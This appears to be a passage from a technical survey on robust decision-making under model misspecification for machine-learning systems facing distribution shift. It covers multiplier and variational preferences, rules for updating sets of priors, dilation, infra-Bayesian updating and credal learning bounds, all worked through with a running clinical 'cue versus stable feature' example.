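The penalty c(P) is never negative and is zero for at least one distribution. The rule is maxmin expected utility if c is zero on a closed, convex set and infinite outside it, and the multiplier rule if c(P) = θ · R(P‖q). If two agents have the same utility function, the one with the lower penalty is more cautious, because it penalises unfavourable distributions less.

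The class needs weak certainty independence, a weaker axiom than Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence. Suppose the agent prefers f to g when each is mixed with the same constant act in the same fixed proportions. Under the weaker axiom, it must still prefer f if a different constant act replaces the first and the proportions stay the same. Its preference may change if the proportions change.

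Adding 3 to every payoff in the cue example therefore adds 3 to both values and doesn't change the choice. Halving every payoff can reverse the choice. At θ = 2 the system prefers the stable feature with the original payoffs, but with payoffs halved it prefers the cue, which is worth 3.50 compared with 2.94 for the stable feature. As with the smooth model, the system is less cautious when the stakes are smaller.

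The general class permits almost any penalty, and some economists doubted that any sensible axiom could single out relative entropy. Strzalecki found that standard axioms do. Multiplier preferences are exactly the variational preferences that also fit second-order expected utility. That rule takes ordinary expectations over lotteries with known odds, applies a separate curved function to the results, and then averages over the unknown states. The result depends on these lotteries, because without them the multiplier rule makes the same choices as expected utility with a more curved utility function.

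### Structured and unstructured models

The multiplier rule starts from one reference, but a designer may have several defensible models and trust none of them completely. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call these structured models. Each has a substantive motivation, such as a scientific theory or an interpretable statistical model. Every other distribution is unstructured, and the agent considers it only as a way in which the structured models might be wrong. With C as the set of structured models, the rule is

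V(f) = min over all P of [E_P(f) + min over q in C of c(P, q)].

The inner minimum is the distance from P to the nearest structured model. It is zero for members of C and positive for everything else, so unstructured models form what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a "protective belt" around the set. If c is θ times relative entropy, the order of the two minimizations can be swapped, and the exponential formula applies to each structured model in turn:

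V(f) = min over q in C of −θ log E_q[e^(−f/θ)].

The designer then never has to search through the unstructured models.

Suppose that hospital records support every p from 0.6 to 0.9 in the cue example. The table compares the two concerns separately and together.

| Structured models | Fear of misspecification | Value of the cue | Value of the stable feature | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | none | 9 | 5.9 | cue |
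| p = 0.9 | θ = 10 | 8.41 | 5.90 | cue |
| p from 0.6 to 0.9 | none | 6 | 5.6 | cue |
| p from 0.6 to 0.9 | θ = 10 | 4.77 | 5.59 | stable feature |

The system keeps using the cue under ambiguity alone or a moderate fear of misspecification alone, but gives it up when the two are combined. In the last row, the cue's worst case is p = 0.36, well below any value the records support.

The axioms complete an incomplete ranking by favouring constant acts, as in the 2010 derivation of maxmin by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler. But here the incomplete ranking puts f above g only if f's penalized value is at least as high as g's under every structured model.

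Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if either ranking satisfies certainty independence, the agent's choices reduce to maxmin over the structured models. They conclude that such an agent is averse to ambiguity but neutral towards misspecification. So if a designer lists candidate deployment distributions and trains against the worst of them, the method makes no allowance for distributions missing from the list.

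Their approach takes C as part of the description of the problem, and the axioms specify how the agent should use it. The Gilboa-Schmeidler theorem instead derives C from the agent's behaviour.

In an earlier version of *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) show that enlarging C, the list of models, makes the agent more cautious if the penalty function stays the same. But they add that a longer list may itself reduce the fear of misspecification, which would justify a larger θ. If the records in the cue example supported every p from 0.5 to 0.9, the cue's value at θ = 10 would fall from 4.77 to 3.80. If the longer list also led the designer to raise θ to 100, the value would instead rise slightly, to 4.88.

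### Separating the two attitudes

Taking the minimum over the structured models assumes a strong aversion to ambiguity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also give a more general rule that omits the axiom favouring constant acts. Formenti uses this rule to study games. The agent first calculates a value of the act for each structured model, including a penalty that reflects its fear of misspecification. It then combines these values using an aggregator, such as a minimum or an average, that reflects its attitude towards ambiguity.

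Suppose the only structured models are p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, with θ = 10. The cue's penalized values are then 4.77 and 8.41, and the stable feature's are 5.59 and 5.90. An agent that takes the minimum chooses the stable feature, while one that averages the values with equal weights chooses the cue, which averages 6.59 against the stable feature's 5.74. Both agents are equally averse to misspecification, so their choices differ only because of their attitudes towards ambiguity.

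Formenti applies the rule to games that people from large populations play repeatedly, with limited feedback about what the others do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to conjectures that are consistent with the feedback the player receives, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires the conjectures to be correct. Formenti lets each player hold a set of structured conjectures, each of which must predict the feedback that the player actually receives, though none has to be true.

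In the standard theory every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, because a correct conjecture is never refuted. Formenti shows that this no longer holds if players fear misspecification. The cue example suggests why. Even if 0.9 is the right probability, a system with θ = 2 chooses the stable feature, although the cue has the higher expected payoff. An agent with correct beliefs may not make the best choice under them, because it doesn't know that they are correct. More informative feedback shrinks the set of equilibria in Formenti's model, but greater caution doesn't always enlarge it, although earlier work on ambiguity might lead one to expect that.

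### Choosing θ

The choice in the cue example depends on θ, so a designer needs to justify its value. If θ is close to zero, each option is worth its lowest payoff in any state with positive reference probability, which is 0 for the cue and 5 for the stable feature. It then makes no difference whether the reference probability is 0.9 or 0.999. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that an analyst who allows for too many kinds of misspecification may be able to say little of value about the decision.

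Strzalecki proposes measuring θ from choices. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The more an agent would give up to bet on the first urn instead of the second, the lower its θ. For a prize worth 10, a bet on the first urn is worth 5. With a reference probability of one half for the second urn, a bet on it is worth 3.80 at θ = 10 and 1.37 at θ = 2. An agent would prefer the stable feature in the cue example only if it valued the bet on the second urn at less than about 1.9, a severe discount from 5.

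However, θ measures trust in a particular reference, so knowing how much someone distrusts an urn doesn't help much in deciding how far to trust a forecast for a new clinic. θ is also in units of utility, so if every payoff is multiplied by ten, θ must be multiplied by ten to keep the same choices.

Another method, which Strzalecki calls heuristic and credits to Hansen, Sargent and Evan Anderson, uses detection-error probabilities. For a given θ, the analyst finds the worst-case distribution and imagines a sample drawn from either that distribution or the reference. A likelihood-ratio test picks whichever distribution makes the sample more probable. The detection-error probability is the test's average error rate over the two cases. If it is high, the agent could easily have failed to detect the worst case from the data, so guarding against it is reasonable. A probability close to zero means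 the agent is guarding against a distribution it would almost certainly have detected.

At θ = 10, the test must distinguish the cue's worst case of 0.77 from the reference of 0.9. It errs about 28% of the time with ten checked deployments and about 3.5% with a hundred. At θ = 2, the worst case is 0.06, and the test errs about 8% of the time with one checked deployment and about 0.01% with ten. A designer who wants an error rate of at least 10% would reject θ = 2 as too cautious after checking a single deployment.

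This reasoning depends on having data from the distribution in question. Economists usually apply the method to historical data that both models try to explain. If the shift hypotheses differ only about deployment, even a million training examples cannot help the test distinguish them. Before any deployment data arrive, the test's error rate is 50% at every θ, the same as guessing. The method therefore cannot set a lower limit on θ when the designer first has to choose it.

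The meaning of θ also depends on the measure of distance. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that if half the chi-squared distance replaces relative entropy, the value of an act under one reference is its mean minus 1/(2θ) times its variance, provided the act's payoffs don't vary too much relative to θ. At θ = 2 and a reference of 0.9, the cue is then worth 6.75 and the stable feature 5.88, so the system picks the cue, whereas with relative entropy it picked the stable feature.

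### Outcomes to which the reference gives probability zero

If the correlation held in every training example and the designer sets its reference probability to 1, any distribution that allows the correlation to fail has infinite relative entropy. The cue is therefore worth 10 and the stable feature 6 at every θ, and even an extremely fearful agent ignores the possibility of failure. Similarly, if a vision system's reference distribution contains only daytime images, the multiplier rule gives it no caution about images taken at night.

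In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' theory, the exclusion follows from an axiom. If every structured model gives probability 1 to two acts having the same outcome, the agent must be indifferent between them in its incomplete ranking. If the reference probability is 1, the agent must therefore treat the cue as equivalent to a sure payoff of 10. The axiom is reasonable if the models are reliable about what is impossible, but an agent that fears all its models are wrong may doubt them about that too. Without the axiom, the representation still holds, but the penalty for such distributions can be finite.

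A designer can keep relative entropy by giving failure a small reference probability. At θ = 2, the system switches to the stable feature once that probability exceeds about 4.5%. But the choice then depends on a small probability for an event that nobody has observed. With several structured models, only one needs to allow the failure. If C contains p = 1 and p = 0.9, the cue is worth 4.49 at θ = 2, the same as with 0.9 alone. The designer must still decide which models to include, but can at least argue from known mechanisms, such as the replacement of a scanner.

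The other remedy is to use a different distance. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) lists common divergences of the form Σ q(ω) · φ(P(ω)/q(ω)), where φ is a convex function. The penalty for moving probability to a state with reference probability zero depends on φ(t)/t as t grows. For relative entropy, this ratio grows without limit, so the penalty is infinite. For variation distance, the sum of |P(ω) − q(ω)| over the states, the ratio approaches 1, so the penalty is finite. With a reference probability of 1 and a penalty of 2 times the variation distance, the cue is worth 4 and the stable feature 6, so the system guards against a failure that never occurred in training. It can do so only if the designer included the failure among the states and gave each option a payoff for it.

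## Theory of updating: which shift hypotheses stay live

A deployed system can collect evidence about how deployment differs from training, and this evidence should change the set of priors it acts on. A shift hypothesis is live if it remains in the set after the data arrive. Maxmin expected utility judges each action by the prior in the set that gives it the lowest expected utility, so adding or removing a single hypothesis can change which action the system chooses.

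Suppose the designer in the cue example lists three hypotheses, under which the correlation from training holds in 95%, 60% or 30% of deployment cases. Staff then check ten cases and find that it held in seven. The relative likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of this result under that hypothesis, divided by the highest probability of the result under any listed hypothesis.

| Share of cases in which the correlation holds | Probability of 7 in 10 | Relative likelihood | Prior weight | Posterior probability |
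|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.215 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last two columns matter only for rules that weight the hypotheses. The cue is still worth 10p and the stable feature 5 + p, so maxmin picks the cue only if the lowest live value of p is above 5/9 (about 0.56).

### Updating every prior

The most direct extension of Bayes' rule applies it to each prior in the set and keeps all the results. In the example this changes nothing, because each hypothesis, taken as a prior, assigns probability 1 to its own value of p, and no observation can change that. After 7 cases in 10, or 7,000 in 10,000, the set still contains 30%, and maxmin still picks the stable feature. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) lists this problem, known as belief inertia, among the main difficulties of credal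 sets.

Data does narrow the range of expected values when the priors are less resistant to evidence. Suppose each prior in the set is a beta distribution whose parameters add up to 2. It then carries as much weight as two earlier cases, and the priors differ in how they split that weight between success and failure. Before any data, the expected value of p ranges from 0 to 1. After 7 successes in 10, it ranges from 7/12 to 9/12, or about 0.58 to 0.75, and maxmin picks the cue. But the designer has to choose the weight in advance. If each prior carried as much weight as ten earlier cases, the same data would give a range of 0.35 to 0.85, and maxmin would pick the stable feature.

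### Likelihood cutoffs

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the data the highest probability. In the example, it keeps only the 60% hypothesis, and the system picks the cue. The rule discards too much when there are few data. If staff had checked a single case and the correlation had held, the rule would have kept only the 95% hypothesis, although that result is just 1.6 times as probable under 95% as under 60%.

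Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule between these extremes. The agent keeps every prior whose likelihood is at least α times the highest, and updates those priors by Bayes' rule. At α = 1 this is maximum-likelihood updating, and as α approaches 0 the agent keeps and updates every prior. In the example, with α = 0.1, only the 60% hypothesis stays live, and an agent using maxmin picks the cue by 6 to 5.6. With α = 0.01, all three hypotheses stay live, and the agent picks the stable feature by 5.3 to 3.

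The agent repeats the test on the whole history after each observation, so a rejected hypothesis can become live again. Suppose the cutoff is 0.1 and the correlation holds in only three of the next ten cases. Over all twenty cases, the 30% hypothesis has a relative likelihood of about 0.26, so it is live again and the agent switches to the stable feature. An agent that had deleted the hypothesis after the first ten cases would keep relying on the cue.

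The designer can choose α by limiting the chance of dropping the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the ratio of a rival's likelihood to the true hypothesis's likelihood has an expected value of at most 1, so it exceeds 1/α with probability at most α, by Markov's inequality. With two rivals, the true hypothesis fails the test with probability at most 2α, which is 20% for a cutoff of 0.1 and 2% for a cutoff of 0.01. A designer who finds 20% too high has a reason to use the lower cutoff, and so to prefer the stable feature.

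The result also depends on which other hypotheses are on the list. If p can take any value, the best fit is 0.7, and a cutoff of 0.1 leaves every p from about 0.37 to 0.93 live. Maxmin then picks the stable feature, although it picked the cue with the same cutoff and data when there were only three hypotheses. That shorter list had nothing between 30% and 60%, where the moderately bad cases lie.

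Epstein and Schneider also distinguish what an agent can learn from what it cannot. In one of their examples, someone draws a ball from a different urn in each period. Each urn holds five balls. A single toss of a fair coin decides whether one ball in every urn is black or white. A different person chooses the other four balls for each urn and must include at least one of each colour. The agent can learn the colour set by the coin, but has no reason to think that past urns are evidence of what the next person will choose. Even when it is sure that the coin set the colour to black, the probability of drawing black from the next urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.8.

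Deployment can have the same structure. If the correlation holds more often in some clinics than in others, for reasons nobody understands, a long record from past clinics leaves ambiguity about the next one. But the model doesn't help the designer decide which features are stable enough to learn. Epstein and Schneider take the division between learnable and unlearnable features as given, and note that their learning rule has no axiomatic foundation of its own.

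Loosening the test that priors must pass can also keep ambiguity from vanishing. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* retains the priors whose expected log-likelihood is close enough to the highest, and a "stubbornness" parameter sets how close it must be. A more stubborn agent is left with more ambiguity in the long run.

### Likelihood cutoffs for trained models

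Machine-learning researchers apply the same cutoff to models. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) keeps every model whose likelihood on the training data is at least α times that of the best model. For a new input, each class gets an interval from the lowest to the highest probability that these models give it. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) turns such intervals into a box-shaped credal set and aims to do so without training many copies of a large model.

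A high cutoff gives narrow intervals that often miss the true value. In an example from *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, ten draws from a process with probability 0.5 gave an estimate of 0.6, and a cutoff of 0.9 excluded the true value. With ten draws, a cutoff of 0.9 includes 0.5 only if exactly five succeed, which happens about 25% of the time. A cutoff of 0.1 includes it about 98% of the time.

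*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* applies the cutoff separately at each input, so that the set depends on how much relevant evidence there is. The method gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1 according to its similarity to the new input x. The sum of these weights is the evidence e(x), and the weighted class frequencies are the local estimate p̂. The set contains every distribution p over the classes for which

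KL(p̂‖p) ≤ log(1/α)/e(x),

where KL is the relative entropy. With two classes, p̂ = 0.7 and α = 0.1, evidence equivalent to 100 examples gives an interval of about 0.60 to 0.79. Evidence equivalent to 10 examples gives 0.37 to 0.93, and evidence equivalent to one example gives 0.02 to almost 1.

The set therefore widens when an input is unlike the training data, but stays narrow under a pure concept shift because the inputs are still familiar. Training likelihoods also can't distinguish shift hypotheses that differ only about deployment, so the calculation for the cue worked only because staff had checked ten deployment cases.

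### Keeping most of the posterior probability

If the designer can defend prior weights, the agent can use posterior probabilities to decide which hypotheses to drop. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that collects its world models in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then applies maxmin to the collected models. The agent can also hand a decision to a human mentor, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might achieve much more than the agent's worst-case value under those models.

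With the prior weights in the table, the 60% and 95% hypotheses have a combined posterior probability of 0.993, so an agent with β = 0.95 excludes the 30% hypothesis and picks the cue. The 30% hypothesis explains the data almost as well as the 95% hypothesis does, but the agent keeps only the latter because of their prior weights. It had already excluded the 30% hypothesis before any data arrived, when the top two hypotheses had a combined weight of 0.98. To keep the 30% hypothesis in the set after the ten cases, β would have to be above 0.993.

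A likelihood cutoff limits the chance of dropping the true hypothesis, whichever one it is. A 95% posterior set limits that chance only on average, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior probability. For a rare but dangerous shift, a designer may care more about having a limit that holds for every hypothesis.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, don't use a cutoff. They want a guardrail that rejects an AI system's action if the probability of harm might be too high. They assume that one of a set of theories is right. The highest probability of harm that any theory predicts would then be a safe bound, but some theories are much less plausible than others. So they multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and use the prediction of the theory with the largest product as the bound.

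They prove that if the observations come independently from a fixed source and the true theory has a positive prior weight, this bound is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't give the sample size at which this begins. If harm means that the correlation fails, the products for the 95%, 60% and 30% hypotheses are 0.018, 0.257 and 0.005. The 60% hypothesis has the largest product, so the bound is its probability of failure, 0.4. If the 30% hypothesis is true, the probability of failure is 0.7, so ten cases are too few for the bound to hold.

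### Dilation

Evidence can also make a set wider, which is called dilation. Suppose someone independently tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. The probability that they match is 1/2 whatever the bias. If the agent sees that the fair coin landed heads, the coins match only if the other also lands heads, and the probability of that ranges from 0 to 1. The range is the same if the fair coin lands tails.

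Before seeing the first coin, a maxmin agent values a bet on a match at half the prize. Afterwards it values the bet at almost nothing, whichever way the coin landed. The wider probability interval is accurate in one sense, because the result now depends entirely on the second coin, which the agent knows nothing about. But it is odd that the agent can foresee this drop in value and doesn't take it into account beforehand.

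Epstein and Schneider's ambiguous urns show a similar effect. Before any draws, the probability that the fixed ball is black is exactly 1/2. After five draws, three of them black, an agent with a cutoff of 0.1 puts that probability between 0.4 and 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.001, the interval widens until about twenty draws, because more draws allow more explanations of what the other balls were, and then narrows as the sample grows.

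*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that updating every prior gives intervals at least as wide as those from either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule. It also cites a 1993 theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman that if updating every prior dilates the probability of an event, the set must contain a distribution under which the event and the evidence are independent. In the coin example, that is the distribution in which the second coin is fair. So dilation is a risk when a designer doesn't know whether a monitoring signal is relevant to an event, or whether it raises or lowers the event's probability.

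Some researchers treat dilation as a reason to change the updating rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies rules that narrow the set. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* adds confidence levels about confidence levels and allows dilation only at the lower ones, although part of that solution rests on a conjecture. A narrower set is an improvement only if the evidence supports it. In the coin example, any rule that keeps the probability of a match near 1/2 after the first toss treats the second coin as close to fair.

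### Dynamic inconsistency and rectangular sets

Updating every prior can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. In Ellsberg's urn, where a third of the marbles are red, a maxmin agent values the bet on blue or yellow at 2/3 and the bet on red or yellow at 1/3. Suppose someone draws a marble, tells the agent whether it is yellow, and lets the agent switch bets.

If the marble is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the probability that it is red ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability that it is blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent then values the bet on red or yellow at 1/3 and the bet on blue or yellow at 0, so it switches to red or yellow. But an agent that always switches in this case gets exactly what the bet on red or yellow pays. Before the draw, it valued that bet at 1/3 and the bet it gave up at 2/3.

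This is dynamic inconsistency. An agent with one prior avoids it because a plan's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible observation, so choosing the best action after each observation gives the best plan. With a set of priors, the worst prior can depend on the observation, and the set may contain no single prior that is worst after every observation.

The inconsistency affects how long an agent keeps gathering evidence. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, studied an agent that updates every prior and chooses when to stop learning and take an irreversible action. Compared with a Bayesian, it tends to learn for too long when its uncertainty is modest. When its uncertainty is high, it may stop too early to avoid learning for too long later. A hospital that used this approach to decide when to end a trial of the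 cue system could therefore end it too early or too late.

A condition called rectangularity removes the inconsistency. A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every prior that can be made by combining one member's distribution over the observations with any member's posterior after each observation. The worst case for a plan then combines the worst distribution over observations with the worst posterior after each one, so the plan that is best before an observation is still best after it. Epstein and Schneider obtain such a set by specifying the agent's beliefs one observation at a time.

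Making an existing set rectangular can discard knowledge. In the urn, the probability that the marble is not yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability that it is red given that it is not yellow. A rectangular set allows every combination of these two values, so the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. The agent then values the bet on red or yellow at 1/3 and the bet on blue or yellow at 0 from the start. It no longer changes its mind, but only because it ignores that a third of the marbles are red. It has also lost the preference that Ellsberg's subjects showed.

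### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, keeps the original set and makes the agent remember the value of outcomes that an observation rules out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simple form of the update for a finite number of outcomes. Each member of the set is a pair (m, b), where m is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor and b is a number called the offset. The value of an act f is

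V(f) = min over (m, b) of [Σ m(ω)f(ω) + b],

with the sum over all outcomes ω. At the start, each m is an ordinary distribution and each b is 0. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent removes them from m and adds their expected payoff, Σ m(ω)g(ω), to b. Here g(ω) is what the agent would have received in the outcome ω. The agent then rescales the set so that an act that always pays 0 has value 0 and an act that always pays 1 has value 1.

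In the urn, let y be the probability of yellow. When the agent learns that the marble is not yellow, m still assigns 1/3 to red and 2/3 − y to blue. Both bets would have paid 1 on yellow, so the offset is y. The bet on red or yellow is now worth 1/3 + y, which is 1/3 in the worst case. The bet on blue or yellow is worth (2/3 − y) + y, which is always 2/3, so the agent keeps its original bet on blue or yellow. The set needs no rescaling.

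With a single prior, the offset is the same for every act. Rescaling removes it and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which is Bayes' rule.

This consistency makes the agent's choice depend on events that it knows did not happen. If neither bet had paid anything on yellow, the offset would have been 0, and the agent would have preferred to bet on red. Two agents with the same priors, evidence and remaining options can therefore choose differently because their past plans differed. One of the axioms behind Epstein and Schneider's model rules this out by requiring that preferences depend only on outcomes that can still occur. Keeping that axiom together with consistent plans and maxmin requires a rectangular set of priors.

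### Hypotheses that no data can separate

Suppose the hospital in the cue example will replace its scanner next year. Under one hypothesis the correlation will survive the change, and under another it will fail. Both give the same probability to everything staff can observe this year, so their likelihoods stay equal however many cases staff check. If no other hypothesis fits the data better, both pass every likelihood cutoff, including α = 1.

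Posterior probabilities don't separate them either, but a posterior set can still drop one. If the second hypothesis starts with a hundredth of the weight of the first, that ratio never changes, and a 95% posterior set never includes the second. The agent then ignores the new scanner entirely because of the prior weights. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case by assuming in their theorem that no two theories give the same distribution of observations. Without that assumption, their bound could stay too low for ever if the true theory had a small prior weight and a more reassuring theory made the same predictions about the data.

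Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true model has a positive prior weight, all the models in the agent's top set eventually make nearly the same predictions as the true model about the agent's future observations. The models agree on what the agent will see if it keeps acting as it has, but they may still disagree about actions it has never tried. This disagreement makes the agent cautious about new actions.

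Lim (2026) analyses the general case of this situation in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*. An identified set contains all the values of an unknown quantity that would give the same distribution of data. Lim considers sets of priors that agree on the probability of each identified set but differ in how they distribute that probability within it. For a system under distribution shift, an identified set would contain all the deployment distributions compatible with one training distribution.

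In Lim's example, a policy has an effect of either −2 or 2 in the study population, with equal probability. The effect in the target population, where a government will apply the policy, lies within 1 of that. The agent's set of priors includes every distribution within those limits whose average effect in the target population is zero. A study then identifies the sign correctly with a known probability, such as 0.9.

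Before the study, approving the policy has an expected payoff of zero under every prior. If the study points to a negative effect, the worst prior puts the effects at −3 and 3, giving approval an expected payoff of −2.4. If it points to a positive effect, the worst prior puts them at −1 and 1, giving approval an expected payoff of 0.8. These two valuations average −0.8, although every prior in the original set gives zero. The agent has combined posteriors from two different priors, which violates the requirement that the average effect be zero. The discrepancy grows with the study's reliability.

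Lim proves that this is impossible if and only if the set of priors restricts each identified set separately. In that case, data change only the weights of the identified sets and leave beliefs within each one unchanged. The restriction to a zero average violates the condition because it links beliefs about the two possible study effects. Lim concludes that agents should apply maxmin after updating only if their set of priors meets the condition.

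A set of all distributions within some relative entropy of a single overall prior generally violates the condition, because it also contains different beliefs about the observable part. Allowing a separate margin within each identified set satisfies the condition. Either way, the hospital needs a different kind of data, such as test images from the new machine, to reduce its ambiguity about the scanner.

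### Feedback of unknown reliability

Staff in the cue example can tell for certain whether the correlation held in a case. Real feedback is often less reliable, and the designer may not know by how much. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies an agent that tries to learn from signals of unknown precision which of two states is true. In the paper's main example, precision is the probability that a signal points to the true state, and it can be anything from 1/2 to 1. The agent commits to a rule that turns any sample of signals into a single belief. The rule's regret is the expected squared difference between that belief and the belief of an observer who knows the precision. The agent chooses the rule with the smallest maximum regret.

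With equal priors and one signal, the agent assigns probability 3/4 to the state that the signal favours. The informed observer would assign it 1/2 if the signal is pure noise and 1 if it is perfect, so the squared difference between the agent's probability and the observer's is at most 1/16. A maxmin agent would treat the signal as noise and learn nothing from it.

When the number of signals n is large, the worst case mixes pure noise with a precision that exceeds 1/2 by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Such signals carry roughly the same total information however large n is, so the largest regret never falls to zero. If the precision is fixed above 1/2, the agent learns the truth, but its error shrinks only like e^(−C√n) for some constant C, while the informed observer's error shrinks exponentially in n.

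The result shows a drawback of robustness that does not appear in the likelihood cutoffs, because the worked example treated the reliability of the evidence as known. In large samples the agent almost always updates less than the informed observer would, although in small samples it can update more. A system built this way might therefore keep avoiding a reliable cue long after the feedback supported using it. The advance commitment is also essential, because if the agent worked out the worst precision separately for each sample, its largest regret would not fall as the sample grew.

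### When the true shift was never listed

A likelihood cutoff compares the listed hypotheses only with one another. Suppose the correlation really holds in 50% of cases, but the list contains only 95%, 60% and 30%. At the true rate, the stable feature is the better choice, by 5.5 to 5. After 10 successes in 20 cases, the 30% hypothesis is live at a cutoff of either 0.1 or 0.01, and maxmin picks the stable feature. After 50 successes in 100, the relative likelihood of the 30% hypothesis has fallen to about 0.001. Only the 60% hypothesis is then live at either cutoff, so the additional data make the system switch to the cue, which is the worse choice.

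Bengio and colleagues note that, in general, when the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to it in relative entropy, which measures how well a hypothesis predicts the observations. Here the distance is 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis, so the 60% hypothesis predicts the observations best even though it is on the wrong side of 5/9.

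A designer can look for this problem by comparing the best listed hypothesis with alternatives outside the list. Getting 500 successes in 1,000 cases is more than 700 million times as probable under a 50% success rate as under a 60% rate, but getting 50 in 100 is only about eight times as probable. The system has switched to the cue by then, so it can start making the wrong choice well before there is strong evidence against its list.

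A longer list reduces the risk. Allowing every p from 0 to 1 would cover this mistake, but not a correlation that changes over time or depends on the patient's age. Cohen and Hutter suggest a much larger class, containing every computable model of the environment, which makes it safe to assume that the true one is included. But nobody can compute the resulting posterior exactly. Aryal and colleagues argue that no workable list can contain the true environment, because the world includes the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions that specifies some features of the environment and leaves the rest unspecified, but the designer still has to choose which features to specify. If every hypothesis assumes that the scanner will stay the same, and nothing in the data contradicts this before it is replaced, neither a cutoff nor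 a comparison with outside alternatives will reveal the omission in time.

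## Learning theory: guarantees when data come from a set of distributions

The rules for updating a set of priors determine which shift hypotheses a system acts on, but they don't limit how many mistakes it makes. Statistical learning theory provides such limits for ordinary training, where all the data come from one distribution. Researchers have extended it to sets of distributions in two ways. Credal learning theory bounds a model's error rate when the set is inferred from several training datasets. Robust bandit theory covers a learner that acts repeatedly and must find out which set it faces.

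### The standard bound

Let H be a finite class of models, and let L_P(h) be the share of cases that model h gets wrong under the distribution P. The learner sees n independent examples from P and picks the model ĥ that makes the fewest mistakes on them. If some model in the class makes no mistakes under P, a condition called realizability, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L_P(ĥ) ≤ (log|H| + log(1/δ))/n.

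Cuzzolin (2024) presents the proof in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*. A model with an error rate above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn). The class contains at most |H| such models, so the probability that any of them fits the sample perfectly is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With 100 models, 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.5%. Without realizability, only the weaker bound from Muandet's lectures holds, which shrinks as 1/√n.

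The bound holds for any P, but only if the deployment data also come from P. Suppose the cue always gave the right answer in training. A model that relies on it then fits every training sample perfectly, and the bound on its error rate approaches zero as n grows. If the cue gives the right answer in only 60% of deployment cases, the model is wrong in the other 40%, however many training examples it fitted.

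Cuzzolin tried to bound a model's largest error rate over a whole credal set and found that the proof does not carry over. The proof needs the best-fitting model to make no mistakes on the sample, but it may make some if realizability holds for only one member of the set and the sample comes from another. One repair Cuzzolin proposes is to assume that for every member of the set, some model makes no mistakes. This restores the perfect fit but does not solve the larger problem that the model relying on the cue can be perfect under the member that produced the sample and poor under another. More examples from the first member will never reveal this. In general, then, a bound on the error rate under the worst member cannot shrink to zero as a sample from one member grows.

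### Credal learning theory

In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) infer a credal set from several training sets, each drawn from its own distribution. The simplest method fits a distribution to each training set and takes all mixtures of the fitted distributions. If the cue matched the answer in 80%, 90% and 95% of cases at three hospitals, the credal set includes every probability p of a match from 0.8 to 0.95.

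A more cautious method lets a fraction ε of the cases at each hospital come from any distribution. With ε = 0.1, the lower end of the interval falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Maxmin expected utility would still pick the cue, and would switch to the stable feature only if ε exceeded about 0.31.

Another method sets a ceiling on the probability of each outcome. Caprio and colleagues give an example with four fitted distributions over three outcomes, where the highest probabilities that any of the four gives to the outcomes are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing each by 0.8, the largest, gives ceilings of 0.5, 1 and 0.75, and the set contains every distribution that stays within these ceilings.

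They also propose a flawed method that works directly with observed frequencies. It takes each example's lowest positive frequency across the training sets as a lower limit on that example's probability. In their illustration, one training set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the other contains six 5s and two 6s. The lower limit for a 4 is therefore 1/3, which excludes the second training set's frequencies because that set contains no 4s. If two training sets have no examples in common, as is usual with images, the lower limits add up to 2, so no distribution satisfies them.

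Once the designer has a credal set C, the learner receives n new labelled examples from the deployment distribution P and fits a model to them. The theory assumes that P belongs to C. In the realizable case, the bound is

L_P(ĥ) ≤ (log|B| + log(1/δ))/n,

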